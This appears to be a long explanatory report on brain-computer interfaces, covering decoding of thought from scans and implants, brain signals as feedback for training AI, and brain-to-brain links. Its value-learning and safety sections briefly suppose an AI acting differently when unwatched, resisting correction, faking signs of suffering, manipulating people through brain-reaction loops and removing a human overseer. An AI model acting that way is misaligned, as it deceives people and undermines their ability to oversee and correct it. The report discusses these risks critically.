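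Discover's *We Want to Hear Your Thoughts* gives an example. A volunteer heard a storyteller say that she hadn't known whether to scream, cry or run away, and had said "Leave me alone!" instead. The decoder produced a version in which she started to scream and cry, then told someone to leave her alone, adding "You can't hurt me." The gist is right, which is remarkable for a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, but the decoder turned something the storyteller had considered into something she had done. An AI that made the same mistake would delete a person's drafts when the person was only wondering whether to delete them.

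The decoder worked only for people who cooperated, and a decoder trained on one person failed on another. In 2025, however, Tang and Alexander Huth used a method related to hyperalignment to adapt existing decoders to new people after scanning each person for about an hour.

Tang's volunteers heard words, so the decoder could have been recovering language as much as meaning. Tomoyasu Horikawa avoided this in 2025 with a technique he called "mind captioning", in which people watched or recalled short silent videos. His program predicted a language model's features from the scan, then kept replacing words in a sentence until its features were similar. News Ghana's *AI Systems Are Getting Closer to Decoding Human Thought* describes the results as detailed accounts of what someone was seeing or imagining. Mind captioning is closer to what Musk meant by sending a concept, because the program supplies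 the words instead of the person.

### CorText: brain activity inside a language model

Horikawa's program only produces captions. In *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025) built CorText, which can answer questions about a brain recording. It is the closest anyone has come to a direct channel from a person to an AI, because the brain activity enters the language model as numbers, without first being converted to text.

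The recordings came from an existing collection in which people looked at up to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes, three times each, in a very powerful fMRI scanner. Bosch and colleagues averaged the three viewings of each picture and fed the result into Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, as follows:

1. They divided the surface of the brain into 100 regions. Call the activity in region *r* while the person looks at a picture *x_r*.
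2. A small neural network for each region, *f_r*, turned that activity into 921 numbers, and a fixed matrix *P* expanded these to 4,096, the length of the list that Llama uses for a token. The result is a "brain token": *e_r = P f_r(x_r)*.
3. They put the 100 brain tokens in front of the tokens of a question, such as "What is in this picture?", so that Llama received *e₁, …, e₁₀₀, q₁, …, q_m*.
4. Llama wrote its answer one token at a time, in the usual way.

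The matrix *P* restricts brain tokens to the directions in which the words of the training captions vary most, so it steers brain activity towards the part of Llama's space that describes pictures. In the first stage of training, Bosch and colleagues left nearly all of Llama unchanged and adjusted the small networks until Llama's answers resembled what people had written about each picture. In the second stage, they also slightly changed how Llama draws on earlier tokens. They trained a separate version for each person. In effect, they used human descriptions of shared pictures to fit the kind of mapping that Lupyan and Clark said brains lack.

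The first test used pictures that CorText had not been trained on. A program based on CLIP scored how well each caption fitted its picture. For the first participant, CorText's most common score was 0.81, while captions written by people averaged 0.87. As a control, Bosch and colleagues trained another version on scrambled brain data. It wrote much the same sentence for every picture and scored 0.46.

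The comparison with people makes CorText look somewhat better than it should, because it compares a most common score with an average. A supplementary table gives the same participant 0.647 and the control 0.376, with seven other participants between 0.569 and 0.642. In one sample caption, for a picture that people described as three young women trying to catch a frisbee, CorText wrote about kids playing with frisbees on a beach. It described a cat as a brown and white bear sitting on a rock, and it tended to confuse surfers with skateboarders.

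CorText also answered more detailed questions, about the number or position of objects, better than the scrambled control did. An older decoder would have needed separate training for each kind of question.

To test how CorText handled something new, the researchers removed every picture of a zebra from the training data, then gave it brain activity from someone looking at one. It described a horse or a giraffe, often in the right surroundings. Llama already had a concept of a zebra, but the mapping had never connected that concept with brain activity, so CorText described the nearest concept that the mapping had learned. When the researchers offered a choice of zebra, surfer and airplane, this version picked "zebra" every time it gave a valid answer. A version trained without surfers did equally well with surfers, while one trained without airplanes recognised them 58% of the time, compared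 with 33% for guessing.

In a last experiment, Bosch and colleagues altered the recordings, without stimulating anyone's brain. They took scans of people looking at scenes with no one in them and raised the activity in the 1% of points that respond most strongly to faces. CorText began to mention people, and did so more often the more they raised the activity. Lowering the activity in scans from scenes that did contain people had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that the captions depend on activity in the points that respond to faces, as they should.

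CorText is still far from reading a request. The participants looked at photographs and had no message to send. The questions went to Llama without the participants' knowledge. The experiment didn't test whether the system could tell what someone wants done with a picture, and an assistant would need to know what the person wants done with the drafts.

### How much comes from the brain

All these systems combine a recording with a language model's expectations. For a decoder like Tang's, the combination is roughly Bayes' rule:

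P(words | recording) ∝ P(recording | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right comes from the brain recording, and the second comes from the language model. Suppose someone with a folder of raft photographs thinks "archive the rafts". The recording favors "rafts" over "drafts" by 3 to 1, but the language model favors "drafts" by 100 to 1 after "archive the". Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 33 to 1 for "drafts", so the decoder wrongly chooses "drafts".

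The language model would be right far more often than not, which is why speech implants use one. But it improves average accuracy while making errors more likely in unusual messages, which carry the most information. It also makes errors harder to notice. T15's system once wrote "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated mostly correct. Because the sentence is fluent, a listener would have no particular reason to suspect that a word was wrong.

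Researchers can estimate the language model's contribution in several ways, including removing it. Khanday (2026) did this in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, using recordings from a participant with ALS. Without any outside language model, the decoder got 24% of characters wrong, and most of the errors concerned where one word ended and the next began. The brain signals alone provided a lot of information, but the resulting text would be hard to read.

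Researchers can also make the decoder's task easier or harder. When T15 first used his implant, the word error rate was 0.44% with a vocabulary of 50 words and 9.8% with 125,000. The brain signals were of the same kind, so the difference mostly reflects how many words the decoder could rule out in advance. The 2025 implant with the one-second delay had a similar advantage, because each test sentence had appeared in training about seven times on average.

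In the counting experiment, an ordinary language model would predict "four" after "three", so it could have produced a rising count by itself. Kunz and colleagues therefore used a model that was limited to numbers and took no account of their order. The count still rose, but it didn't when they ran the same analysis on sentences unrelated to counting.

Context can mislead researchers even when no language model writes the output. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, used 19 scalp electrodes to record one person reading about 240,000 words, one at a time. The decoder ranked the correct word among its top ten more often than chance. But a network that processes several words in a row can do well by using the story's context, or by learning which words tend to come at which point, without identifying the word on the screen. Jain controlled for each separately and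 found that some information about individual words remained.

For CorText, the scrambled control does this. It received no useful information from the brain, yet it scored more than half as much as the real system by either set of figures, so the difference between the two scores is a better guide to what the brain contributed than the real system's score alone. The control shows that the brain data helped on average, but not which words in a caption came from the scan. When CorText described a bear on a rock, the scan may have supplied an animal sitting down, and Llama the rest.

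It may become harder to tell what the language model has changed. In T15's system, engineers can look at the sound probabilities before the language model changes them. Newer designs, such as the one in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025), feed brain activity straight into a large language model, as CorText does, and train the whole system together. That may well reduce errors, but it leaves no intermediate version to check.

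### Authorship and privacy

If a language model supplies part of a sentence, it isn't obvious whose sentence it is. T15 has the final say because he can correct or reject what appears on the screen. Jiang requires this kind of confirmation before a decoded state counts as something a person has said. But corrections take effort, and T15 left mistakes in about a quarter of his sentences, as people do with autocorrect. The stakes are higher when the sentence is an instruction and an AI carries it out before anyone has read it.

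Musk's answer to worries about privacy was that people would have to will each message. The experiments on inner speech suggest that engineers have to build this condition into the device. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempts to speak could also decode words that participants merely thought, at better than chance. They tested two safeguards:

- For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. It then ignored inner speech almost entirely and decoded attempts to speak as well as before. They tested this only on stored recordings.
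- For implants that decode inner speech, they had the system wait until the user thought of a keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, it judged whether she had thought of the keyword with 98.75% accuracy, the equivalent of one mistake in 80.

One mistake in 80 is good for an experiment. But if enough of the mistakes are false alarms, someone who wears the implant all day could still have private words appear on the screen fairly often.

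Stored recordings raise a different problem, because other people could later use them for new purposes. T15 can switch on a privacy mode in which the system saves nothing, but otherwise it uses his data to train the decoder. CorText suggests that if someone agrees to a scan so that researchers can study how the brain represents scenes, other people could later use the data to answer questions on subjects that nobody mentioned at the time. Llama may generate details that the scan doesn't support, and these could still harm the person if an employer or a court believed them.

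Chile has written protection for brain activity into its constitution, and Colorado and California treat neural data as especially sensitive, according to an f-news article on Musk's October posts. UNESCO has warned that companies and governments could use brain data for marketing and surveillance. In November 2025, it adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

Data rules govern what a company may do with a recording. They would not help someone whose implant showed a colleague a remark they had meant to keep private, so the decoder has to provide that protection. But the same protection can block thoughts the AI needs. Suppose a person tells an AI to tidy a folder of drafts and thinks "but not the ones for Monday" without trying to say it. A decoder that treats inner speech as silence would discard that exception, and the AI could delete Monday's drafts.

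## Brain signals as a way to tell an AI what a person wants

An AI asked to tidy a folder could learn from the person's brain activity as well as from the request. If that activity shows alarm when a draft disappears, the AI might learn to leave drafts alone, even though nobody mentioned them. Some AI safety researchers hope that AI could learn what people want better from such signals than from words or ratings. In experiments so far, the signals have given some indication of whether a person approves, but AIs haven't clearly learned more from them than they would from a button press.

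### What brain data might add

Most of the specific proposals come from conversations with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. They are motivated by a shortage of data. Someone who answers questions for half an hour produces a few pages of text, while a device recording their brain would produce far more data. But Hubinger asked how much of that data would be left after removing the noise.

Developers train language models to predict what people write. One proposal is to also train a model to predict part of a recording of the writer's brain activity, in the hope that it would learn to reach a sentence roughly as a person does, instead of through some inhuman concept that happens to produce the same words.

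Brain recordings could also provide more detailed feedback on an AI's answers. People usually give each answer a single rating, even though it can be funny, slightly cruel and too long at once. Few people could score every answer on 15 scales, but a recording might capture several reactions together. However, some of the brain areas involved are deep and hard for current devices to record.

The proposal people mention most often is value learning, which means inferring what someone values from evidence about them. Behaviour usually fits several explanations. A person who never deletes a draft may be sentimental, cautious or just busy, and brain data might rule some of these out. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists a more ambitious version, inferring the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning tends to reduce. The paper proposes copying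 only particular properties, such as the ability to cooperate, because human brains also produce wars and prejudice.

### The grounding problem

Researchers can't tell from a recording alone which pattern means approval. They have to record people who are also giving ratings or making choices, and train a decoder to predict those. The decoder then inherits some of the errors in its training examples. Suppose a person's rating *r* has three parts:

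r = v + b + e

Here *v* is how much the person really favours the result, *b* is a consistent bias such as politeness, and *e* is a random slip. With enough examples, a decoder learns the average rating that goes with each recording *x*:

E[r | x] = E[v | x] + E[b | x]

Mistakes in the ratings used to train a decoder average out if they are unrelated to the brain recordings, so the decoder could be more accurate than any single rating. But it will still learn any consistent bias in the ratings. If someone politely approves of everything an assistant does, the decoder will learn to classify polite toleration as approval. Some bias is likely, because people are often wrong about their own reasons.

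Researchers could calibrate the decoder against behaviour instead, such as whether the person later restores a deleted draft. This avoids the problem of polite answers, but people also do things they regret. Kang, Khorasani and colleagues (2023), in *Neural computations for brain machine interface applications*, suggest adding a computational model of how people learn and decide, which would narrow down what a noisy signal could mean. Such models are also built from data on behaviour or brain activity, so they too need to be checked against what people want.

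A third option is to train the decoder on cases where the right answer is known, then use it on cases where the answer is unknown. Experiments with error signals have tried this.

### Error signals as a reward

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. When someone notices a mistake, even a machine's, the EEG shows a characteristic dip called the error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this response is involuntary, so people can give feedback without interrupting what they are doing. That makes the signal attractive for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward.

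In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues had five volunteers watch a program play simple computer games. A decoder trained on EEG signals from a game of catching eggs also worked on a maze, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A decoder trained on the maze itself scored 0.89. Each volunteer reacted to about 500 moves, which takes 13 minutes at one move every 1.5 seconds. With a reward based on these reactions, the program learned 2.25 times faster than without human feedback.

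Xu and colleagues also tested a simpler signal. They asked anonymous online workers to press one key when the program moved correctly and another when it didn't. At the same pace as in the EEG test, and after excluding the least active workers, the key presses were right for 74% of correct moves but only 53% of wrong ones. The EEG decoder averaged 70% for correct moves and 73% for wrong ones across 12 people. This is the best evidence that brain signals can work better than key presses, but it is weak. The two groups were different people in different settings, and most of the workers said they wanted at least 1.5 seconds per move. The researchers never trained a program on the key presses, so nobody knows how fast it would have learned. Because a maze has a right answer, the experiment also measured whether people notice mistakes, not what they prefer.

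Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used error signals decoded from EEG to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The lower the decoder's estimated probability of an error, the larger the arm's reward. The arm also received rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions. By the last third of training, it succeeded 39% of the time. An arm without the EEG reward never succeeded, and one with a hand-designed reward succeeded 54% of the time.

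Kim replayed EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot for an earlier study. None of them saw the simulated arm, so presumably a rule in the simulation determined which of its movements counted as mistakes. The experiment suggests that an arm can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but it can't show that the arm learned how people want it to move. Kim also didn't compare the EEG signal with a button.

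### Satisfaction with pictures

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a preference. Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 AI-generated pictures alongside the instructions that had produced them, and pressed a button to rate each one "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best decoder predicted the answer correctly 81% of the time from EEG recorded up to 0.3 seconds before the press, compared with 50% for guessing.

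The researchers then used the decoder in a feedback loop. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, another AI model criticised the picture and rewrote the instruction, up to five times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o generating the pictures, the five people who judged the results were satisfied with 65% of first pictures and 92% of final ones. An appendix gives a figure of only 70 to 75% for the strongest generators, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

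It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the brain signals. Zhang and colleagues compared the final pictures only with the first ones. The second model could see both the picture and the instruction, so it might have fixed a wrong number of ice cubes without the EEG data. To find out, they would have needed to run the same loop with no brain signal or a random one.

The decoder predicted button presses, so the obvious, simpler alternative would have been to use the presses themselves. If its errors were equally common in both directions, a prediction with 81% accuracy conveys about 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit for a reliable press and up to 3.3 bits for a rating from 1 to 10. The decoder would therefore mainly benefit people who can't press a button. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this use, but they tested the decoder only on healthy volunteers.

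### Models tuned on brain recordings

Other researchers have used brain data to change the model itself, as in the proposal about imitation. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They trained three small speech models to predict the recordings from the audio. Afterwards, the models were better at predicting new recordings in brain areas involved in processing meaning, and did better on several language tasks.

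The controls make this more convincing than most work on brain data. Models trained on scrambled recordings improved less, and so did models trained to match a larger speech model. But when the researchers replaced the brain recordings with the hidden states of text models such as GPT-2, performance improved on the two tasks where brain data had helped most. So at least some of the benefit seems to be available without brain recordings.

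Understanding a story is also different from knowing what a listener wants. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, ran a more relevant test, using fMRI recordings of people judging whether actions were morally wrong. In 450 runs, they trained four language models on written moral questions, with or without the recordings. Adding brain data gave no consistent improvement. One model's average accuracy was 80.6% with the recordings and 79.0% without, while another's was 52.9% with them and 64.1% without. Results varied widely between runs. The models didn't become significantly better at predicting brain activity either. All four were small and old, with under a billion parameters each, so a larger model with more recordings might still benefit.

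### Reactions and settled preferences

Even a perfect decoder would detect a person's reaction, which may differ from what they want. Someone may wince when an old draft disappears and be glad the next day that it is gone. Some mistakes are also easier to detect from reactions than others. In Xu and colleagues' maze, the decoder recognised 77% of wrong moves and 72% of failures to move. An assistant trained on such signals might learn to avoid deleting things but learn less about what it had failed to do.

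Ratings, like brain signals, reflect a person's reaction at one moment, so this is no reason to prefer ratings. A designer could record reactions on several occasions, or respond to a reaction by asking the person a question instead of treating it as a reward.

When a person hasn't made up their mind, the best use of brain signals may be to detect that hesitation so the AI can check with them before acting. However, Zhang and colleagues dropped every trial in which a volunteer gave different answers when asked twice, because they expected uncertainty to produce a less distinct signal. This improved the training data but removed the cases where a person most needs an AI to detect doubt.

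The brain may not hold settled values for a device to read. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, doubts that the brain clearly separates what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. If it doesn't, more electrodes would produce a more detailed record of conflicting impulses, and someone would still have to decide which impulses the AI should act on.

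### Understanding a person and sharing their aims

Brain data could improve an AI's knowledge of what a person wants without changing the AI's aims, which determine how it uses that knowledge. Similarly, a skilled fraudster is more dangerous because he understands his victims well.

Value learning is meant to give an AI the aim of satisfying its best estimate of what a person wants, so a better estimate would give it a better aim. But developers first have to give the AI that aim, and rewarding it for good reactions may not do so, whether those reactions are brain signals or ratings. An assistant rewarded for avoiding error signals could learn to protect a person's drafts, or it could learn to delete them when nobody is watching.

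Better data could remove a safeguard. In some designs, an AI defers to people because it is uncertain what they want. As it becomes more confident that it can predict their wishes, it has less reason to accept a correction.

These worries apply mostly to AI with aims of its own. The assistant that misread "tidy up" may have had no aim beyond carrying out the request. If so, its main problem was that it didn't understand the person well enough.

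### Closer access and influence

An AI that can write to someone's brain might be able to change what the person wants instead of satisfying it. niplav thinks people have some defences against manipulation through speech, because they have always had to deal with it, but none against manipulation of their neurons. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) also raise autonomy as a concern about implants for healthy people.

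A device that only reads brain signals is safer, because an AI couldn't use it to take control of someone's neurons. But niplav warns that an AI could still manipulate people who inspect its inner workings, for example by making their tools show signs that it is suffering. Brain readings could also make manipulation through a screen more effective, because the AI could detect whether each attempt was working. Zhang and colleagues' loop shows a picture, reads the reaction and changes the picture. A shop could run the same loop with advertisements and stop when the customer's resistance weakened. Sending only a coarse verdict from the device would protect other thoughts but wouldn't prevent this manipulation, because the loop can run on that verdict alone. It matters more who chooses the loop's goal, and whether the person can see it and switch it off.

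### Whether the research is worthwhile

In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns is optimistic that brain interfaces could help people oversee advanced AI in real time and intervene faster, and he examines whether this could be feasible within five years. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment, suggests that someone with an interface might follow an AI's reasoning closely enough to spot a bad plan, and that better brain recordings might also help researchers understand artificial networks.

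niplav's main objection is that someone at a keyboard can already do everything that a person with an interface could do, only more slowly. If an interface doubles the speed of human supervision, an AI that becomes twice as fast cancels the gain. The people trying to make AI more capable could use the same interfaces. An AI with different aims would also have reason to remove a human who could interfere with it, so merging with an AI helps only if it is already safe. After weighing the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of this research by a factor of about 1.5, but still preferred work on understanding the inside of AI models.

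The objection about speed is convincing for supervision but less so for value learning, which depends on whether a recording contains something about a person's wants that they couldn't type, even with unlimited time.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test this with real folders. An AI would propose changes to each participant's files under one of four conditions:

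- **Text alone:** the participant describes what they want and answers the AI's questions.
- **Text and ratings:** the participant also rates sample changes from 1 to 10.
- **Text and brain signals:** the participant looks at the same samples while a device records their brain, but gives no ratings.
- **Text and mismatched signals:** the AI receives another participant's recordings, to show how much it can do without useful brain data.

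Everyone would spend the same amount of time on the task. A week later, participants would review the changes without knowing which condition had produced them, and say which they would keep. The researchers should calibrate the decoder on delayed verdicts of this kind from earlier sessions, because a decoder trained on immediate ratings would inherit their bias. They should also calibrate the ratings the same way, so that neither signal has an advantage.

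Detecting a rise in endorsement from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 judged changes per condition by the usual statistical standards. That is 25 changes from each of 50 people, though the study would need somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If brain signals did better than ratings, they would contain information about what people want that ratings miss. If the two did equally well, brain signals would still save effort and help people who can't move, but most other people could use ratings.

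## Experiments and cases that link one brain to another

Sending messages into a person's brain relies on stimulation, which makes neurons fire with an electric current, a magnetic pulse or ultrasound. So far, stimulation can make people see flashes of light, feel touches or move a hand, but nobody seems to have used it to give someone a chosen idea.

### Flashes of light

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, works like a distorted map in which neighbouring points respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Current from an electrode at one of these points usually makes a person see a small spot of light, called a phosphene. Engineers hope to form pictures from many such spots.

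These experiments have not got very far. In 2024, researchers in Spain gave a 96-electrode implant to a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight through a brain injury. UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* explains that most visual implants send fixed patterns of current, although people's brains respond to them very differently. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict how this man's brain would respond. According to Origo's *Új remény a vakoknak* (2026), this let them produce the brain activity they wanted more precisely and with less current. The man still saw only flashes, dots and simple shapes. His recorded brain activity predicted what he saw better than the electrode settings did, so a device that stimulates the brain probably needs to record its activity as well.

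An earlier participant, a woman who had been blind for 16 years, saw phosphenes (spots of light) from 88 of her 96 electrodes. After training, she could recognise letters such as I, L and O, according to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*. Letters are hard to recognise partly because the spots don't automatically merge into a shape. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* describes people who couldn't make out a letter when several electrodes fired together, but could when they fired one after another, as if someone were tracing the letter.

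Other implants have more electrodes, but their makers promise little more detail. The Intracortical Visual Prosthesis had 400 electrodes in its first participant and 512 in its second, according to Stephan, Troyk and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*, and 544 in its third, according to GeekWeek's *Naukowcy omijają oczy. Implant ICVP wysyła obraz bezpośrednio do mózgu*. The developers compare the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander, and Laws (2026) notes in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that it won't let anyone read or recognise a relative's face.

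Neuralink has not yet put its visual implant, Blindsight, in a human brain. Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first human implant would come "soon", according to *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026). In the company's tests, a monkey responded to artificial visual cues about two thirds of the time, The Debrief reports.

### Edges, objects and a cat

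The part of the cortex that handles touch also contains a map, in this case of the body. Valle, Alamari and colleagues, in *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human cortex*, stimulated it in two people with spinal cord injuries, using electrodes whose sensations lay in a row on a finger. Without knowing what the experiment was for, both participants reported feeling an edge. The 2024 preprint of the study, which Science published in 2025, gives these results:

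| What participants had to identify | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an edge (3 electrodes) | 85% and 65% | 33% |
| Shape felt on the index finger | 82% and 50% | 20% and 33% |
| Direction of movement across the skin | 76% and 78% | 25% |
| Pen, can or ball (9 electrodes, one participant) | 79% | 33% |

In the best of these results, one participant identified the correct shape out of five 82% of the time. Each touch therefore conveyed about 1.3 bits, if his errors were spread evenly.

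Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025), in *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, tried to convey what objects feel like through brain stimulation. Three paralysed men touched pictures of a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast and a key on a tablet, and adjusted the stimulation until it felt right. They were mostly pleased. One man felt a "smooth silkiness" and some warmth when he touched the picture of the cat.

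The researchers then replayed the sensations without the pictures. The three men matched 36%, 37% and 22% of them to the right object, when guessing would give 20%. The two more successful men could usually tell soft objects from hard ones, so the stimulation conveyed some information. But when the researchers repeated the test weeks later, with sensations chosen from different days, all three did no better than guessing. Two of them were almost completely certain of their answers, whether right or wrong.

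The pictures had evidently contributed much of the sensation of touching a cat. Verbaarschot and colleagues reply that someone stroking a real cat can usually see it too, which is fair for a prosthetic hand. But this reliance on sight is a serious problem for a message, because the recipient needs to know what the sender meant before they can feel it.

### Why a concept is harder to evoke

Engineers know roughly where to stimulate the brain to make someone see a flash on the left or feel a touch on the thumb, because the cortex has maps of space and skin. They have no comparable map for concepts such as "archive" or "draft". The activity behind a concept seems to involve many neurons in several areas, mixed with neurons that do other things, and an electrode activates whatever neurons are near it. For this reason, Rao, Stocco and colleagues expected links between brains to be limited to sights,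 sounds and movements in the near future (*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, 2014).

Sensations are also easier to calibrate than thoughts. A blind person can point to where a flash appeared, and the engineer can adjust the current. Calibrating a thought would again depend on words, because the person has no way to point to it.

Brain stimulation occasionally produces a richer experience than a flash of light. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the temporal lobes of epilepsy patients during surgery. A minority reported hearing a song or seeing a remembered scene, though Penfield couldn't choose which song they heard.

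An easier way to send a concept is to evoke a sensation that the person already knows how to interpret. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* reviews experiments in which monkeys that had learned to recognise letters on a screen could also recognise them when stimulation produced the same shapes. A person who can read could receive the word "archive" this way, one letter at a time, which would amount to an unusual way of reading.

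### Three experiments between people

The best-known experiments linked people without surgery, using EEG to read from the sender's brain and transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) to write to the receiver's. In TMS, a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which causes a current in the cortex underneath. Apart from the work of Rao and colleagues, these experiments appear in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) and *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019).

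| Experiment | What arrived | Bits per signal or trial | Result | Agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | A hand twitch or nothing | 0.24 to 0.81 | 83%, 25% and 38% of rockets destroyed | The sender imagines moving a hand to fire |
| Grau and colleagues | A flash or no flash | About 0.5 and 0.76, from the error rates | 89% and 96% of signals correct | A flash means 1; a cipher turns 1s and 0s into letters |
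| Jiang and colleagues | A flash or no flash from each of two senders | 0.34 from the reliable sender | 81% of blocks placed correctly | A flash means "rotate" |

Rao and colleagues' experiment worked like this:

1. The sender watched a game in which either an enemy rocket or a friendly supply plane crossed the screen. To shoot at a rocket, he imagined moving his right hand.
2. Imagining a movement weakens a particular rhythm in the EEG. Software used this change to move a cursor, and when the cursor reached a target, it sent a signal over the internet.
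3. In a building about a mile away, a coil stimulated the area that controls the receiver's wrist. His hand jerked up, fell onto a touchpad and fired the cannon.

The receiver couldn't see the game because he faced a blank wall, and he listened to music or an audiobook. When the researchers turned the coil so that the pulse no longer moved his hand, the pair hit no targets, which is good evidence that the signal came through the link.

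The published figures for information transfer overstate how well the link worked, because they compare the computer's "fire" commands with the receiver's presses and leave out errors in reading the sender's brain. The second pair scored 0.54 and 0.65 bits per trial by this measure, yet they shot down 25% of the rockets and 19% of the friendly planes. Comparing what was on the screen with what the receiver's hand did gives about 0.004 bits per trial for that pair, and about 0.16 and 0.22 for the other two. For safety, the researchers also left at least 20 seconds between pulses, which limited the link to 0.05 bits per second, 200 times slower than Zheng and Meister's figure for human behaviour.

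Grau and colleagues sent the greetings "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. A cipher turned each four-letter word into 20 bits, and the researchers sent seven copies in scrambled order, for a total of 140 bits. The sender imagined moving their hands for a 1 and their feet for a 0. A robot then turned a magnetic coil over the receiver's head so that its pulse either produced a flash of light or didn't, and the receiver said whether they had seen one.

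The copies were necessary because, with 11% of the signals wrong, as in the first transmission, a single copy of 20 bits would have arrived intact only about 10% of the time. Taking the majority of seven copies raises that to about 92%, assuming independent errors. But at two bits a minute, sending "hola" this way took 70 minutes. The receiver also could not recognise the greeting in the scrambled flashes. To understand it, someone had to decode the reports with the cipher and know Spanish or Catalan.

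In BrainNet, three people at a time played a game like Tetris. The receiver had to decide whether to rotate a falling block but couldn't see the gap it had to fill. Two senders could see the gap, and each answered by looking at one of two lamps that flashed at different rates. The visual cortex follows the rhythm of the lamp a person attends to, so the EEG showed which answer each sender had chosen. An eye tracker could probably have shown this too. The receiver saw a flash, or none, for each sender in turn, and then also answered by looking at a lamp.

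BrainNet had two features that the earlier experiments lacked. The senders could see the receiver's decision and send a correction, much as people repair misunderstandings in conversation. The software also made one sender's advice wrong in 10 of the 16 trials, and because the receivers saw after each trial whether the block had fitted, they learned over the session to follow the other sender. This supports Lupyan and Clark's view that people can learn to use a link through a shared task, although these receivers already knew what a flash meant and only had to learn whom to trust.

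Jiang and colleagues estimate that their small samples could inflate the information figures by about 0.045 bits. They call this negligible, which is true for the reliable sender, but it could account for nearly all of the unreliable sender's 0.051 bits.

### Later work and animals

Little has changed since then. In *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans* (2017), Lee, Kim and colleagues used focused ultrasound instead of a coil, but again sent only one bit, a choice between left and right, to the brain area for the corresponding hand. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) predicts an "Internet of Thoughts" that would exchange emotions and knowledge between people and AI, but its example of a working link is BrainNet. Faster mobile networks would not help much, because in Rao and colleagues' experiment the internet accounted for only about 10 of the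 650 milliseconds between the command and the end of the hand movement.

Researchers have gone further with implanted animals. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes an experiment by Pais-Vieira and colleagues in which electrodes recorded one rat's motor cortex as it did one of two tasks, and stimulation in a second rat's brain led it to do the same task. In another experiment, by Deadwyler and colleagues, patterns from the hippocampus, an area involved in memory, improved untrained rats' performance on a memory task. This is the most interesting animal result because the hippocampus does not directly control movement or receive touch. Still, the stimulation may have given the untrained rats a useful cue rather than another rat's memory.

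Pais-Vieira's group later linked several rats' brains to solve computational problems, including forecasting the weather from a local airport's data. The rats knew nothing about the task or each other's part in it, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so linked brains can evidently produce a correct answer that none of the animals understands.

### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are twins joined at the head. Brain scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that pass signals from every sense except smell to the cortex. The twins are the closest real case to the children Lupyan and Clark imagined, who grow up with an open channel between their brains.

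The scans are the strongest evidence. Susan Dominus described another test in The New York Times Magazine in 2011. When the girls were two, doctors covered Krista's eyes and flashed a light at Tatiana. Electrodes on Krista's scalp recorded a strong response over her visual cortex, and the same happened when the girls swapped roles. The doctors did not publish the results, and scalp electrodes can pick up activity from a distance, so part of the response may have come from the other twin's brain.

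Dominus also saw Tatiana put a hand below her own breastbone and say "Whoa" while Krista drank through a straw. *Inseparable*, a 2017 documentary from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, followed the twins' daily life. Observations like these are suggestive but are not controlled tests. Each twin can feel the other's head move and has had a lifetime to learn what the other is likely to do.

The more remarkable claims come from the family and the twins. Relatives told Dominus that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. According to CBC, the twins can see through each other's eyes and control some of each other's limbs, and they call their silent exchange of thoughts "talking in our heads". The claim that they exchange thoughts would be hard to test even with their full cooperation, because if researchers showed one twin a word and the other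 named it, she might have seen it through her sister's eyes.

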